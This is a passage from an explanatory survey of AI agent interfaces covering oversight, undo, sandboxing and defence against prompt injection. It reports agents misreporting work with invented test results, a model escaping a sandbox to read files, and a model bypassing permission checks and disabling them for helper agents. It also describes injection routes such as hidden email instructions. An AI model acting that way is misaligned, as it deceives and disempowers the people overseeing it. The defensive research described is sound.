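Many users can't read code, which is an objection to the argument in *NaSh*. Zhang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of explainability. They describe calls to a programming interface as hidden from the user, whereas a screen agent's clicks and typing are visible as they happen. People already know what menus and forms look like, so they can follow the work and step in.

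#### Reading code and explanations of code

The objection is well founded. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave 32 beginning programmers short Python functions written by a language model and asked them to predict the output for three inputs. The students succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks. Some functions were deliberately wrong, including one that was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the results, but then reversed every word back. People who have never programmed would presumably do worse.

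An explanation in ordinary language doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals descriptions of data analyses that a model had programmed. The researchers corrected the descriptions to match the code, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered bonuses for finding them. Participants still missed many serious flaws. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second study, eight of nine participants noticed when the description was set out in separate steps, but only four of nine did when it also listed alternative methods.

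Experience helps people check generated code, but it doesn't make their checking reliable. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several scientists reported reading generated code line by line, but the usage logs contained errors that users appeared to have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, but when the code passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident.

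This is a particular problem for scripts. Both versions of the log-file script run without an error message on an ordinary folder, so nothing prompts the user to look more closely at the one that also deletes hidden files.

#### Watching the screen

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they watch it work on familiar screens. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 employees of a large technology company the live browser view, the text trace and the screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

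A screen agent's visible steps are useful only if somebody watches them. Participants in that study wanted to do other work while the slow agent ran and review the result later. A person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 software developers, who described their oversight as spot checks and quick judgements rather than full reviews.

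Following an agent's steps can even create false confidence. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. The study was small and used different tasks for each design, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

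The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original display.

None of these studies gave people the same faulty run as a script, a call log and a recording, so they can't show which record is easiest to check. They suggest that people notice concrete signs of failure more readily than faults in a plausible method. For someone who can't read code, the most useful view of a script may therefore be a trial run on sample files. If `.system.log` appears in the list of deleted files, the user can object without knowing how `find` works. But this works only if the sample folder contains a hidden file, so a person or an analysis tool has to identify that case beforehand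 and include one.

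## Debugging and undoing what an agent did

Debugging an agent's work involves noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, fixing it so that the error doesn't recur, and restoring whatever the agent damaged. If a clean-up script deletes `.system.log` by mistake, the user might notice when another program fails because the file is missing. The cause could be a `find` command that includes hidden files. Changing the command protects hidden files in later runs, but `.system.log` still has to be restored.

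*NaSh* describes shell use as a cycle that includes developing, inspecting and reverting. Users notice and locate a fault while inspecting, restore the system by reverting, and return to developing to correct the fault. Gyawali and colleagues expect models to make inspecting and reverting harder. They warn that if users don't revert fully after each failed attempt, partial results can build up and leave the system in an inconsistent state.

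### Faults that give no sign

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Agents were much worse at noticing. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. People mostly report damage they have seen, so late discoveries are probably more common than these figures suggest.

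Faults in screen agents can be just as hard to notice. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the part of the harness that takes screenshots, performs clicks and reports the results. They confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source programs that let a model operate a screen, and sorted the failures into 11 patterns with three underlying causes.

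| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets a wrong or incomplete view of the screen | 26.3% | The agent's own status window covered a Send button and took the click, so the message never went out |
| The harness continues although the next step is invalid, not ready or getting nowhere | 55.5% | Taking a screenshot closed a drop-down menu, and the agent kept reopening it |
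| The feedback doesn't match the current state | 18.2% | A tool reported success before the screen had updated |

In 119 of the failures, the program did the wrong thing without crashing or stopping. The researchers first confirmed 99 faults from issue reports, then looked for the same mistakes in the other programs, so the percentages measure how widespread each coding mistake is, not how often users encounter it.

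The faults in this study were in the harness, which is ordinary code that a developer can read and repair. This weakens one premise of *NaSh*, that when a model acts by clicking, the fault lies in a decision nobody can examine. Shao and colleagues also wrote a program that searches such code for missing checks. On 20 more applications, it reported 150 faults, of which 86 were real, and missed another 26 real ones. Code analysis can therefore help with agents that click, although it can't find a model's errors of judgement, and most users will never repair a harness.

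### Finding the step that went wrong

The record of a run can be very long. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) examines two failed runs of a team of agents, with 71 and 90 messages and more than 6,000 words each. Five Microsoft developers interviewed for the paper said that agents often make a reasonable plan, carry out the first few steps correctly and then get stuck on a later one. They wanted breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen place so that a person can look at its state.

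*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger for coding agents. It displays a run as two parallel conversations, one between the harness and the model and one between the harness and the tools, and shows how the code changed along the way. Users can advance one step at a time and edit a prompt or tool call before it takes effect. In a small study with 12 participants, those using the debugger found 60% of the bugs, compared with 17% for those reading raw logs. Participants understood what the agent had done almost equally well with the debugger (67%) and with raw logs (64%). The bugs were in the harness rather than in the model's choices.

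Finding the fault in even a short run can take several minutes. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave six people screen recordings of web agents failing at tasks such as searching for flights. Each person reviewed three failed runs and spent an average of about five minutes looking for the faults in each. The agent typically took between 46 seconds and 2 minutes 38 seconds to carry out one of these tasks. Many of the faults were small, such as a filter that the agent had failed to apply, and participants sometimes couldn't tell whether the agent or the website had caused the failure.

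Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that someone can fix it. Participants in the *DiLLS* (2026) user study, for example, had to diagnose failures and suggest improvements, but they had no time to try their suggestions.

### What a user can change

The interface determines what there is to edit.

| What the user edits | Where this is possible | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | All three interfaces | The model starts again and may change steps that were right |
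| A step in the trajectory | Direct calls and graphical input | Earlier steps stand, and the model chooses the later ones again |
| A line of code | Scripts | The other lines stay as they were |

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets users edit earlier messages in an agent run. The tool saves every agent's state before each message. When a user edits a message, it restores the state from that point and resumes the run. A user who suspects that an instruction was too vague can make it more specific and see whether the agents now succeed.

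*NaSh* goes too far in suggesting that users can do little when a model reacts wrongly to a result. They can't edit how the model decides, but they can change the input it received or replace the action it chose. Scripts have the advantage that a corrected line of code also applies to later runs, whereas an edited trajectory repairs only one.

#### Editing a screen agent's plan

Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, give the users of a screen agent a written plan to edit. At any moment the plan has two parts, the completed steps C and the remaining steps U. A correction may change only the second part:

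(C, U) → (C, U′)

This rule stops the model from rewriting the whole plan when the user objects to one step. The user can edit the remaining steps directly, give an instruction in words or draw on the screenshot to show where the agent should click. In an early study, all six participants found drawing more precise than words for pointing at things, though several weren't sure how a drawing would affect the plan. The rule doesn't undo completed steps. If the agent has typed a number into the wrong spreadsheet cell, the revised plan needs a new step to remove it.

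To test the system, the researchers chose 38 OSWorld-Verified tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier published results. Working alone in Plover, the agent completed 12 of them and wholly or partly failed the other 26. The paper's first author then reran those 26 tasks, intervening about twice per task. This time 17 succeeded completely and six partly. In two of the three remaining failures, an early planning mistake had spread through the steps that depended on it.

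Venkatesan and colleagues present this as an upper limit because an expert on the system made the corrections. They also didn't compare the result with running the 26 tasks again without corrections. Twelve tasks from the original list of failures had already succeeded without help, though in a different harness, so some of the others would probably also have succeeded on a second unaided attempt.

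#### Editing a reusable workflow

In Liu and colleagues' first study, the six participants also edited the written plans that the failing agents had followed. This took about 15 more minutes for three tasks and raised the success rate by only about five percentage points, from 68.1% with the original plans. One participant pointed out that they could have done the task themselves in the time it took to write the instructions.

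ReUseIt tries to make these corrections automatically. It runs a task and several variations five times each, and has a model compare the failures with the successes. The model uses the failures to write conditions to check, and the successes to write actions to try if a check fails. In one of the failed flight searches, the agent pressed the plus sign for children instead of the one for adults. A suitable check would confirm that the page shows the right number of adults before the agent presses Search. If a check still fails after three retries, the system shows the user where the problem occurred and suggests what to do.

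On 15 kinds of web task, the average success rate was 24.2% with only a prompt, 48.6% with an ordinary plan and 70.1% with the new workflow. Without the suggested recovery actions, the new workflow's rate was 50.1%. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o judged whether runs had succeeded, and its judgments matched a person's in only 78% of the cases the researchers checked. In a second study, with nine people, users' edits barely improved the workflows, from 86.5% to 87.0%.

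A ReUseIt workflow is text that a user can read, correct and keep, but it isn't a script, because the model interprets it again on every run. A correction can therefore last without being written as code, though code makes it more certain how the computer will carry it out.

#### When a small fix changes everything

That certainty applies only if the rest of the script stays the same. Many users would ask the model to make the correction, and Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that it may return a drastically rewritten script. Suppose the user wants the original log-file loop to delete renamed logs such as `app.log.1` as well. Changing the first line would be enough:

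```
for file in /logs/*.log /logs/*.log.[0-9]*; do
```

But the model might replace the entire loop with this:

```
find /logs -type f -name '*.log*' -delete
```

The new version deletes `app.log.1` as requested, but it also deletes `.system.log` and `archive/march.log`, which the loop did not delete. The user now has to check a different program, and earlier runs of the old one give little reason to trust the new one.

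*NaSh* would let users supply examples of correct behaviour, which it would save as tests and run after each change. A test folder in which `.system.log` must remain would catch the mistake above. A user who knows the shell can avoid the problem by editing the line directly.

### Restoring files

Zhong and colleagues found that, where the outcome was known, 31% of the reported harm was easy to reverse, 29% took considerable effort to reverse, and 40% was at least partly permanent. Programmers often rely on Git, which records versions of the files in a project, but 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project. Git also skips files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete Git's own records.

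One remedy is to keep an agent's changes separate until the user has seen them. An overlay file system presents two layers of files as one. The lower layer contains the real files, and the upper layer starts empty and collects every change. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, use an overlay in a tool called `try`, which a user types in front of another command. With the script for deleting log files, it works like this:

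1. `try` places an empty upper layer over the real files and starts the script in the combined view.
2. When the script deletes `app.log`, the overlay puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer. The marker hides the file from the script, but the real file is still there. If the script had edited the file, the overlay would have copied it to the upper layer and changed the copy.
3. When the script finishes, `try` lists what the upper layer contains:

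```
/logs/app.log     (deleted)
/logs/error.log   (deleted)
```

4. The user applies all of the changes, some of them or none. Applying a deletion removes the real file, and rejecting everything discards the upper layer.

The list in step 3 is an effect summary. If it had included `.system.log`, the user could have rejected the file's deletion before it happened. Lamprou and colleagues report that people often rejected changes when a command had written outside the expected folder or altered more files than they expected. Mbox, a sandbox from MIT CSAIL that predates language model agents, also let users examine a program's changes and choose which to keep.

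An effect summary lists the files that changed but doesn't show whether their new contents are right. It also leaves out files that a program only read, although `try` can record these separately. A command that installs software may change thousands of files, so `try` has an optional add-on that uses a language model to condense the list, which reintroduces the risk of model error.

The delay is small for most uses. A command that does almost nothing takes about 0.17 seconds under `try`, and five scripts written by ChatGPT took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long as usual.

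#### NaSh's inverse overlay

Gyawali and colleagues want users to be able to undo a change long after it happened, which an ordinary overlay doesn't support well. Other programs can't see the changes until the user applies them, and the user can't undo them after that. If the user waits to decide, each new operation adds a layer, and the computer must search more layers to find a file. Changes to some special system files also have no effect inside an overlay.

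Their proposed alternative, the inverse overlay, changes the real files immediately and keeps the old versions in a separate layer.

| | Overlay | Inverse overlay |
|---|---|---|
| What the layer stores | New versions | Old versions |
| When other programs see the change | After the user accepts it | Immediately |
| Accepting the change | Copies the new versions over the real files | Discards the old versions |
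| Undoing the change | Discards the new versions | Puts the old versions back |

The old versions take up disk space but don't slow down ordinary work. When space runs short, the system could discard the oldest ones. The drawback of relying on old versions to undo changes is that a harmful change takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

### A deletion noticed a day later

At 5 pm on Monday, the script deletes `app.log` and `error.log`. Overnight, a web server creates a new `app.log` and starts writing to it. On Tuesday morning, the user needs Monday's entries to investigate a fault.

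With an ordinary overlay, the old files are gone if the user accepted the deletions on Monday. If the user postponed the decision, the files never left the real folder, and the server added its entries to the old `app.log`. Nothing needs restoring in that case, but accepting the deletions on Tuesday would also remove the overnight entries.

An inverse overlay keeps the old versions available. The system can put `error.log` back, but putting back the old `app.log` would overwrite the new one. NaSh would give each version of a file a number and an identifier, detect that `app.log` had changed since the deletion, and ask the user what to do. It would also let the user restore only some of the files. Here the user could restore `error.log` and save Monday's `app.log` under another name.

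Replacing the new `app.log` could also hide later log entries. On Linux, a server that already has the file open may keep writing to it after another file has taken its name, and those entries would end up in a file that no longer appears in the folder.

Two operations can conflict without changing the same file. If one operation installs a software package and a later one installs a second package that depends on it, undoing only the first operation leaves the second package broken. Comparing file versions won't reveal this conflict. Gyawali and colleagues say that detecting such conflicts would require extensive tracing of what programs read, plus hints from the programs.

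Restoring a snapshot of the whole disk from Monday afternoon would recover both logs but lose everything the user and other programs had done since. *EvoUndo* (2026) tests a similar problem, in which the system has to undo one change to an agent's harness but keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases because it always removes the later change too. Saving only the parts that a change affects worked best, provided that the system knew their exact earlier state.

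### Undo without scripts

Undo, like an effect summary, doesn't require the agent to write a script. An overlay records changes to local files, whether they come from a loop, a single `rm` command or a file manager the agent operates with a mouse. Gyawali and colleagues point out that people could use NaSh's sandbox without the rest of the system.

Zhong and colleagues built such a system for direct calls, a file system called YoloFS. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code-formatting program also deleted documents. Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the projects without YoloFS, but with it, the agent noticed the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot in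 eight.

In the other three, the agent decided the changes were normal. One command copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of the usual process. YoloFS still held these changes for review, but nobody reviewed them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user would have objected.

*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot after every tool call, so that a user can return to the moment just before a mistake. On nine system-administration tasks, the system added about 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full snapshots.

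Undoing clicks is harder when an application keeps part of its state in memory. If a system restores a spreadsheet file while the spreadsheet program is open, the program still holds the unwanted version and may save it over the restored file. *DeltaBox* (2026) therefore saves and restores files and running programs together. This isn't enough for web pages, because much of their state is on someone else's server. AGDebugger records only the page's address and scroll position, which its developers consider good enough for the agent to resume the task.

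### Messages, payments and other outside effects

Restoring a snapshot can't remove a sent message from the recipient's inbox. After an action like this, the most a system can do is send a second request that counteracts the first. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that rents a server from a cloud provider and then fails a later check. Restoring the local files leaves the server running, so the system has to ask the provider to shut it down, and the user may still have to pay for the time it ran.

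*GoEX* (2024) proposes that users check an action after it has happened and undo it if necessary. For actions without a reliable undo, it tries to limit the possible damage. According to Gyawali and colleagues, GoEX has a language model supply the actions that would reverse a request to an outside service. The model could get these wrong too, so Gyawali and colleagues suggest that the service's developers write an undo routine for each operation.

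Each response from the service would then state the conditions for undoing the operation, such as a deadline. If a travel site books a hotel that allows cancellation for 24 hours and a flight that allows it for two, the user has two hours to undo the whole trip. Some operations could not be undone.

Delaying an agent's outside actions is safer than taking them immediately. *Cordon* (2026) holds these actions together with the agent's local changes and releases them only when the user or system accepts the whole task. This works well for an email at the end of a job, but it can't work for a booking if the next step needs the booking number. NaSh would ask the user before a script contacts an outside service, but would first run every part of the script that doesn't depend on the answer. In one data-analysis script, this would reduce four requests for permission to one.

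The harness has to recognise an action before it can hold it back or ask about it. This is easy with a direct call to a tool named `send_email`. It is also feasible with a script if the script may contact outside services only through approved programs such as `curl`, as Gyawali and colleagues suggest. A click at (412, 310) could send a payment or open a menu, and Bechard and colleagues couldn't tell such clicks apart in their browser logs. Graphical input is therefore the riskiest of the three interfaces for actions that nobody can undo, while direct calls are at least as easy to control as scripts.

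## Security: hostile instructions, authority and confinement

An agent can also do harm by following a stranger's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make it follow those instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the request and may carry it out. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without choosing a particular victim.

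The attack works because the user's request and the email reach the model in the same prompt. Harnesses label which text came from whom, and developers train models to give the user priority, but training doesn't guarantee that they always will. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The danger depends on where hostile text can reach the model, what authority the agent holds, and when software can check an action.

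| Interface | Where hostile text gets in | What the agent can do | When software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | Tool descriptions and results, including file contents | Whatever the tools or the shell account permit | Before each call, by name and arguments |
| Graphical input | Anything on the screen | Whatever the logged-in user can do | Before each click, by position or by the control's label |
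| Scripts | Anything the model read before writing, or that the script passes to a model | Whatever the script's process may do | Before the run, as a whole, and again during it |

### Where hostile text gets in

Even log files can carry an attack. Web servers usually log details that visitors send, such as their browser's name, which a visitor can replace with any text. A stranger can therefore write instructions into `app.log` without an account on the computer, and an agent that opens the log to decide whether it still matters will read them.

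Screen agents have the least control over what they read. According to Anthropic, web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts loaded by a page can all carry instructions for a browser agent. A screenshot also includes anything else visible on the screen, such as a chat notification.

Hostile text can reach a model before it makes its first tool call. The harness puts each tool's description in the prompt, so whoever runs the tool's server can include instructions in the description. Malik and colleagues list manipulated descriptions and harmful tool results among the main risks of MCP, and recommend that organisations connect only to approved servers.

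A script can avoid hostile instructions in the data it handles if the model writes it from the user's request alone. The loop that deletes `/logs/*.log` never shows the model the contents of a log, so a sentence in `app.log` can't change what the loop does. But a model that has read the logs first may write a script that serves the attacker. Writing the script without looking first can reduce performance, though. The phone agent in *AutoRPA* did much worse when the model wrote code without an exploratory run.

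### What the agent has authority to do

A screen agent in the user's own browser has access to the user's logged-in sessions. After a login, the browser stores a cookie, a piece of data that it sends with each later request to identify the user. A bank's server receives the same cookie whether the user or the agent clicked, so it accepts requests from either. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider who lacks authority can trick the program into using its authority for them. A separate browser profile, logged in only to the sites a task requires, limits the accounts an outsider could reach this way.

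Developers can limit an agent's access more narrowly with a dedicated tool than with a shell. Malik and colleagues compare two ways of letting an agent query a company's customer database. In one, the agent runs a database program in the shell with an administrator's credentials, which would also let it delete tables. In the other, it calls a `query_database` tool whose server holds the credentials and accepts only requests that read data.

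An administrator can limit what an agent does through any interface, including a shell, by giving it a restricted account. For example, an agent that runs a database program from the command line with a read-only account can't delete tables. The conclusion that shell access is "all-or-nothing", and that its risks can't be fixed without abandoning the command line, goes too far because it assumes an unrestricted shell.

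A tool can also be too broad to offer much protection. The single `api_call` tool that Bechard and colleagues tested accepts any request that the platform accepts. It is still easier to restrict than a browser, because the request's method is a separate argument. A harness could allow GET requests, which normally only read data, and hold back DELETE requests.

A script has whatever authority its process has. If the user starts it from an ordinary shell, it can read and change all of that user's files and contact any address on the internet, even if its task is small. The log-file script appears to need access only to /logs, but the operating system doesn't confine it to that directory unless somebody sets a limit.

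### When software can check an action

With direct calls, the harness can stop any call before it runs. However, ordinary calls can be harmful in combination. Agents often read private files and send web requests, but reading a private key and then sending it to an unknown address is theft. To catch this, a checker that examines each call separately would need to keep a record of the earlier one.

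A script puts both steps in front of the checker at once, before either has happened. But some of its values don't exist yet. Consider a program that sends a document named in some meeting notes:

```
name = find_document_name(notes)
send_email("bob@example.com", attachment=get_file(name))
```

The program's text shows that a file will go to Bob, but not which file, so a thorough checker has to check again when the program runs. With a screen agent, the harness receives a position or a control's label before each click. A label such as "Pay now" is useful, but the page supplies it, so a hostile page can put any label on any button.

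### Measured attack rates

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives separate results for coding, tools, screens and browsers. One set comes from a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan, a security company, chose these attacks from its public competitions because they worked on several models. The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

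In Gray Swan's tests, an attacker with 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used tools, for an overall rate of 1.0%. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special defences against prompt injection.

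Fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something new. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks. Shade learned on the test scenarios themselves, an advantage few real attackers would have. For browsers, Anthropic used professional testers' attacks that had worked against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7.

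The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the safeguards also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
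| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, human testers | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding results mostly measure Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.1. When a filter for cybersecurity misuse flags a request, Anthropic's service passes it to Opus 4.8, the older model. This happened to 95% of the requests with the original Shade and about 64% with the stronger version. In the stronger test, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a successful attack. But the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them.

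Claude Sonnet 5 allows a cleaner comparison because the service redirected none of its requests in the original coding test. Without probes, 0.3% of attack attempts succeeded in that test and 2.25% succeeded in the screen test. The stronger Shade attacker raised the coding rate to 19.47%. For this model, changing the attacker had a much larger effect than changing the interface.

#### Attempts and scenarios

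The share of successful attempts and the share of scenarios breached measure different things. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 2.64% chance of success, Fable 5.1's overall rate in the browser, ten attempts per scenario would breach about 24% of the scenarios. The testers breached 9%, so their successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. The share of scenarios breached is the better measure of whether a determined attacker can get in, while the share of successful attempts is more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance.

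This distinction matters for comparisons over time. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The comparable figure for Fable 5.1 is the 14% of scenarios breached (two of 14), not the 0.07% of attempts that succeeded.

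In February, agents were vulnerable when using the screen and appeared secure when coding. In September, the Shade tests showed the reverse, while the fixed attacks still succeeded most often on screens. These results don't support a lasting ranking of the interfaces by safety. They also don't separate out generated scripts, since a coding agent normally mixes direct calls and code.

### Confining a process

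A sandbox limits the damage even if an attack succeeds, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. On Linux, a harness could confine the log-file script in these steps:

1. It starts a new process in its own user namespace. A namespace gives a process a separate view of one part of the system. In a user namespace, the process can have an administrator's powers over its own enclosure without having them outside.
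2. It adds a mount namespace, which controls the visible files. The process gets /logs with permission to change it, and the system's programs with permission only to read and run them. The user's home folder isn't there at all.
3. It adds a process namespace, usually called a pid namespace, so the script can't find or stop the user's other programs.
4. It adds a network namespace with no connection to the outside. If the task needs the internet, the harness can provide a single route through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved addresses.
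5. It installs a filter on system calls. The filter refuses operations that the script has no reason to use, such as attaching new disks or inspecting another program's memory.
6. It starts the script. Every program that the script starts, such as `rm`, has the same limits.

*NaSh* would use new user, process and network namespaces in this way, and its inverse overlay would handle changes to files.

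A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. A hijacked script with free network access could send away every file it can read. Even with limited network access, a script that can write anywhere could alter a file that the user's shell runs at login, and the altered commands would then run outside the sandbox with full network access.

#### What a system-call filter receives

Seccomp, a standard Linux filter for system calls, receives each call's number and raw arguments. When `rm` makes a system call to delete `/logs/app.log`, seccomp can identify it as a deletion. But the argument that identifies the file is only the memory address of its name, and seccomp can't read the memory at that address. It can therefore block all deletions or allow them all, but it can't allow them only in `/logs`.

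Linux can restrict access to folders and files through mechanisms such as Landlock, which lets a program give up its access to everything outside a chosen set of folders. A script with permission to delete files in `/logs` can still delete a `notes.txt` stored there, because the kernel enforces the folder boundary and has no information about which files the user considers logs.

#### Escapes

Namespaces and filters rely on the same kernel as the rest of the computer, so a fault in the kernel can let a confined process escape. A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, which adds another barrier.

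Confinement matters more as models get better at finding faults. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, without its usual safeguards, could write exploits that gained extra privileges on well-protected operating systems. During outside testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, the model used a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the model's November successor as less inclined to escape in controlled tests. Those tests measure how a model tends to behave, but a sandbox has to contain the model even when it behaves differently.

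### Why the kernel can't interpret a click

When an agent clicks on a button in a web application, the following happens:

1. The harness passes the position (412, 310) to the display system, which passes it to the browser.
2. The browser works out which button is there and runs the page's code for it.
3. The code composes a request, for example to delete a record or make a payment.
4. The browser encrypts the request and asks the kernel to send the resulting bytes.
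5. The company's server decrypts the request and carries it out.

The kernel on the agent's machine helps send each request, but the request is already encrypted when it reaches the kernel. Opening a message and paying an invoice can involve the same system calls, with different contents that the kernel can't read. The deletion or payment happens on the company's server, which the user's sandbox doesn't control. A network limit can block the bank's website altogether, but an agent allowed to use the site to read a balance can also use it to send money.

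Scripts have the same problem when they contact outside services. Gyawali and colleagues note that tracing system calls can't identify these requests, because programs encrypt them first. NaSh could use the approved programs they propose to read the address and arguments before encryption. For a click, a harness would have to examine the request inside the browser and determine what it means to the application.

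### Asking the user

Many harnesses ask the user before taking an action that could do harm. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 93% of the requests were reasonable, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93%. A better measure would be how often people approve requests they should refuse, which can't be calculated from the overall rate. Still, a person who has agreed to dozens of harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

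A sandbox reduces how often an agent needs to ask for permission, because the agent can run commands freely inside it and the harness prompts the user only when a command needs something outside. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure comes from one company's staff and measures prompts rather than successful attacks, but the remaining prompts should at least concern actions with wider consequences.

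The wording of a question matters too. Gyawali and colleagues doubt that users would understand a raw web request, so they suggest adding an explanation from the service's documentation. They also suggest showing which local files the data came from. If a script was about to send the contents of a private key, the user would see the key's file name next to the request.

#### Letting software decide

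Companies increasingly have another model review an agent's actions. Claude Code's default setting, called auto mode, combines the probes described above with a classifier that can block a tool call. The probes check incoming text and the classifier checks outgoing actions, so an attacker has to get past both.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. On an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, it reduced the share of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The test wasn't designed to measure prompt injection, and an attacker who can mislead one model may also be able to mislead the reviewer.

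Permission checks also work only if the agent can't switch them off. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model got around a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with the checks disabled. In these incidents, which made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model was trying to finish the user's task. A limit that the kernel enforces on both the harness and the agent would have stayed in force even when the agent bypassed or disabled these checks.

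### CaMeL

With sandboxes and reviewers, hostile text may still influence the agent's plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system meant to prevent this. A model writes a program from the user's request before reading anything untrusted, and a special interpreter runs that program.

Take one of their examples, in which a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The necessary details are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit. In simplified form, the program might be:

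```
notes   = get_notes("last meeting")
address = extract(notes, "Bob's email address")
name    = extract(notes, "the document Bob asked for")
doc     = get_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

CaMeL handles it as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes the program. It never receives the notes.
2. The interpreter runs the program one operation at a time. It attaches a label to every value, which records where the value came from and who may read it.
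3. When the program calls `extract`, a second model reads the notes and returns the requested detail. This model has no tools, so an instruction in the notes can't make it send or delete anything.
4. Each result inherits the labels of the data behind it. The interpreter therefore knows that both `address` and `name` came from the notes.
5. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks a security policy written in ordinary code. The policy might require that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. If the check fails, the system refuses the action or asks the user.

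Fixing the program in advance stops the notes from adding a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, but an attacker can still replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. The labels allow the policy to block that email, because the attacker has no permission to read the document.

#### Why the program matters

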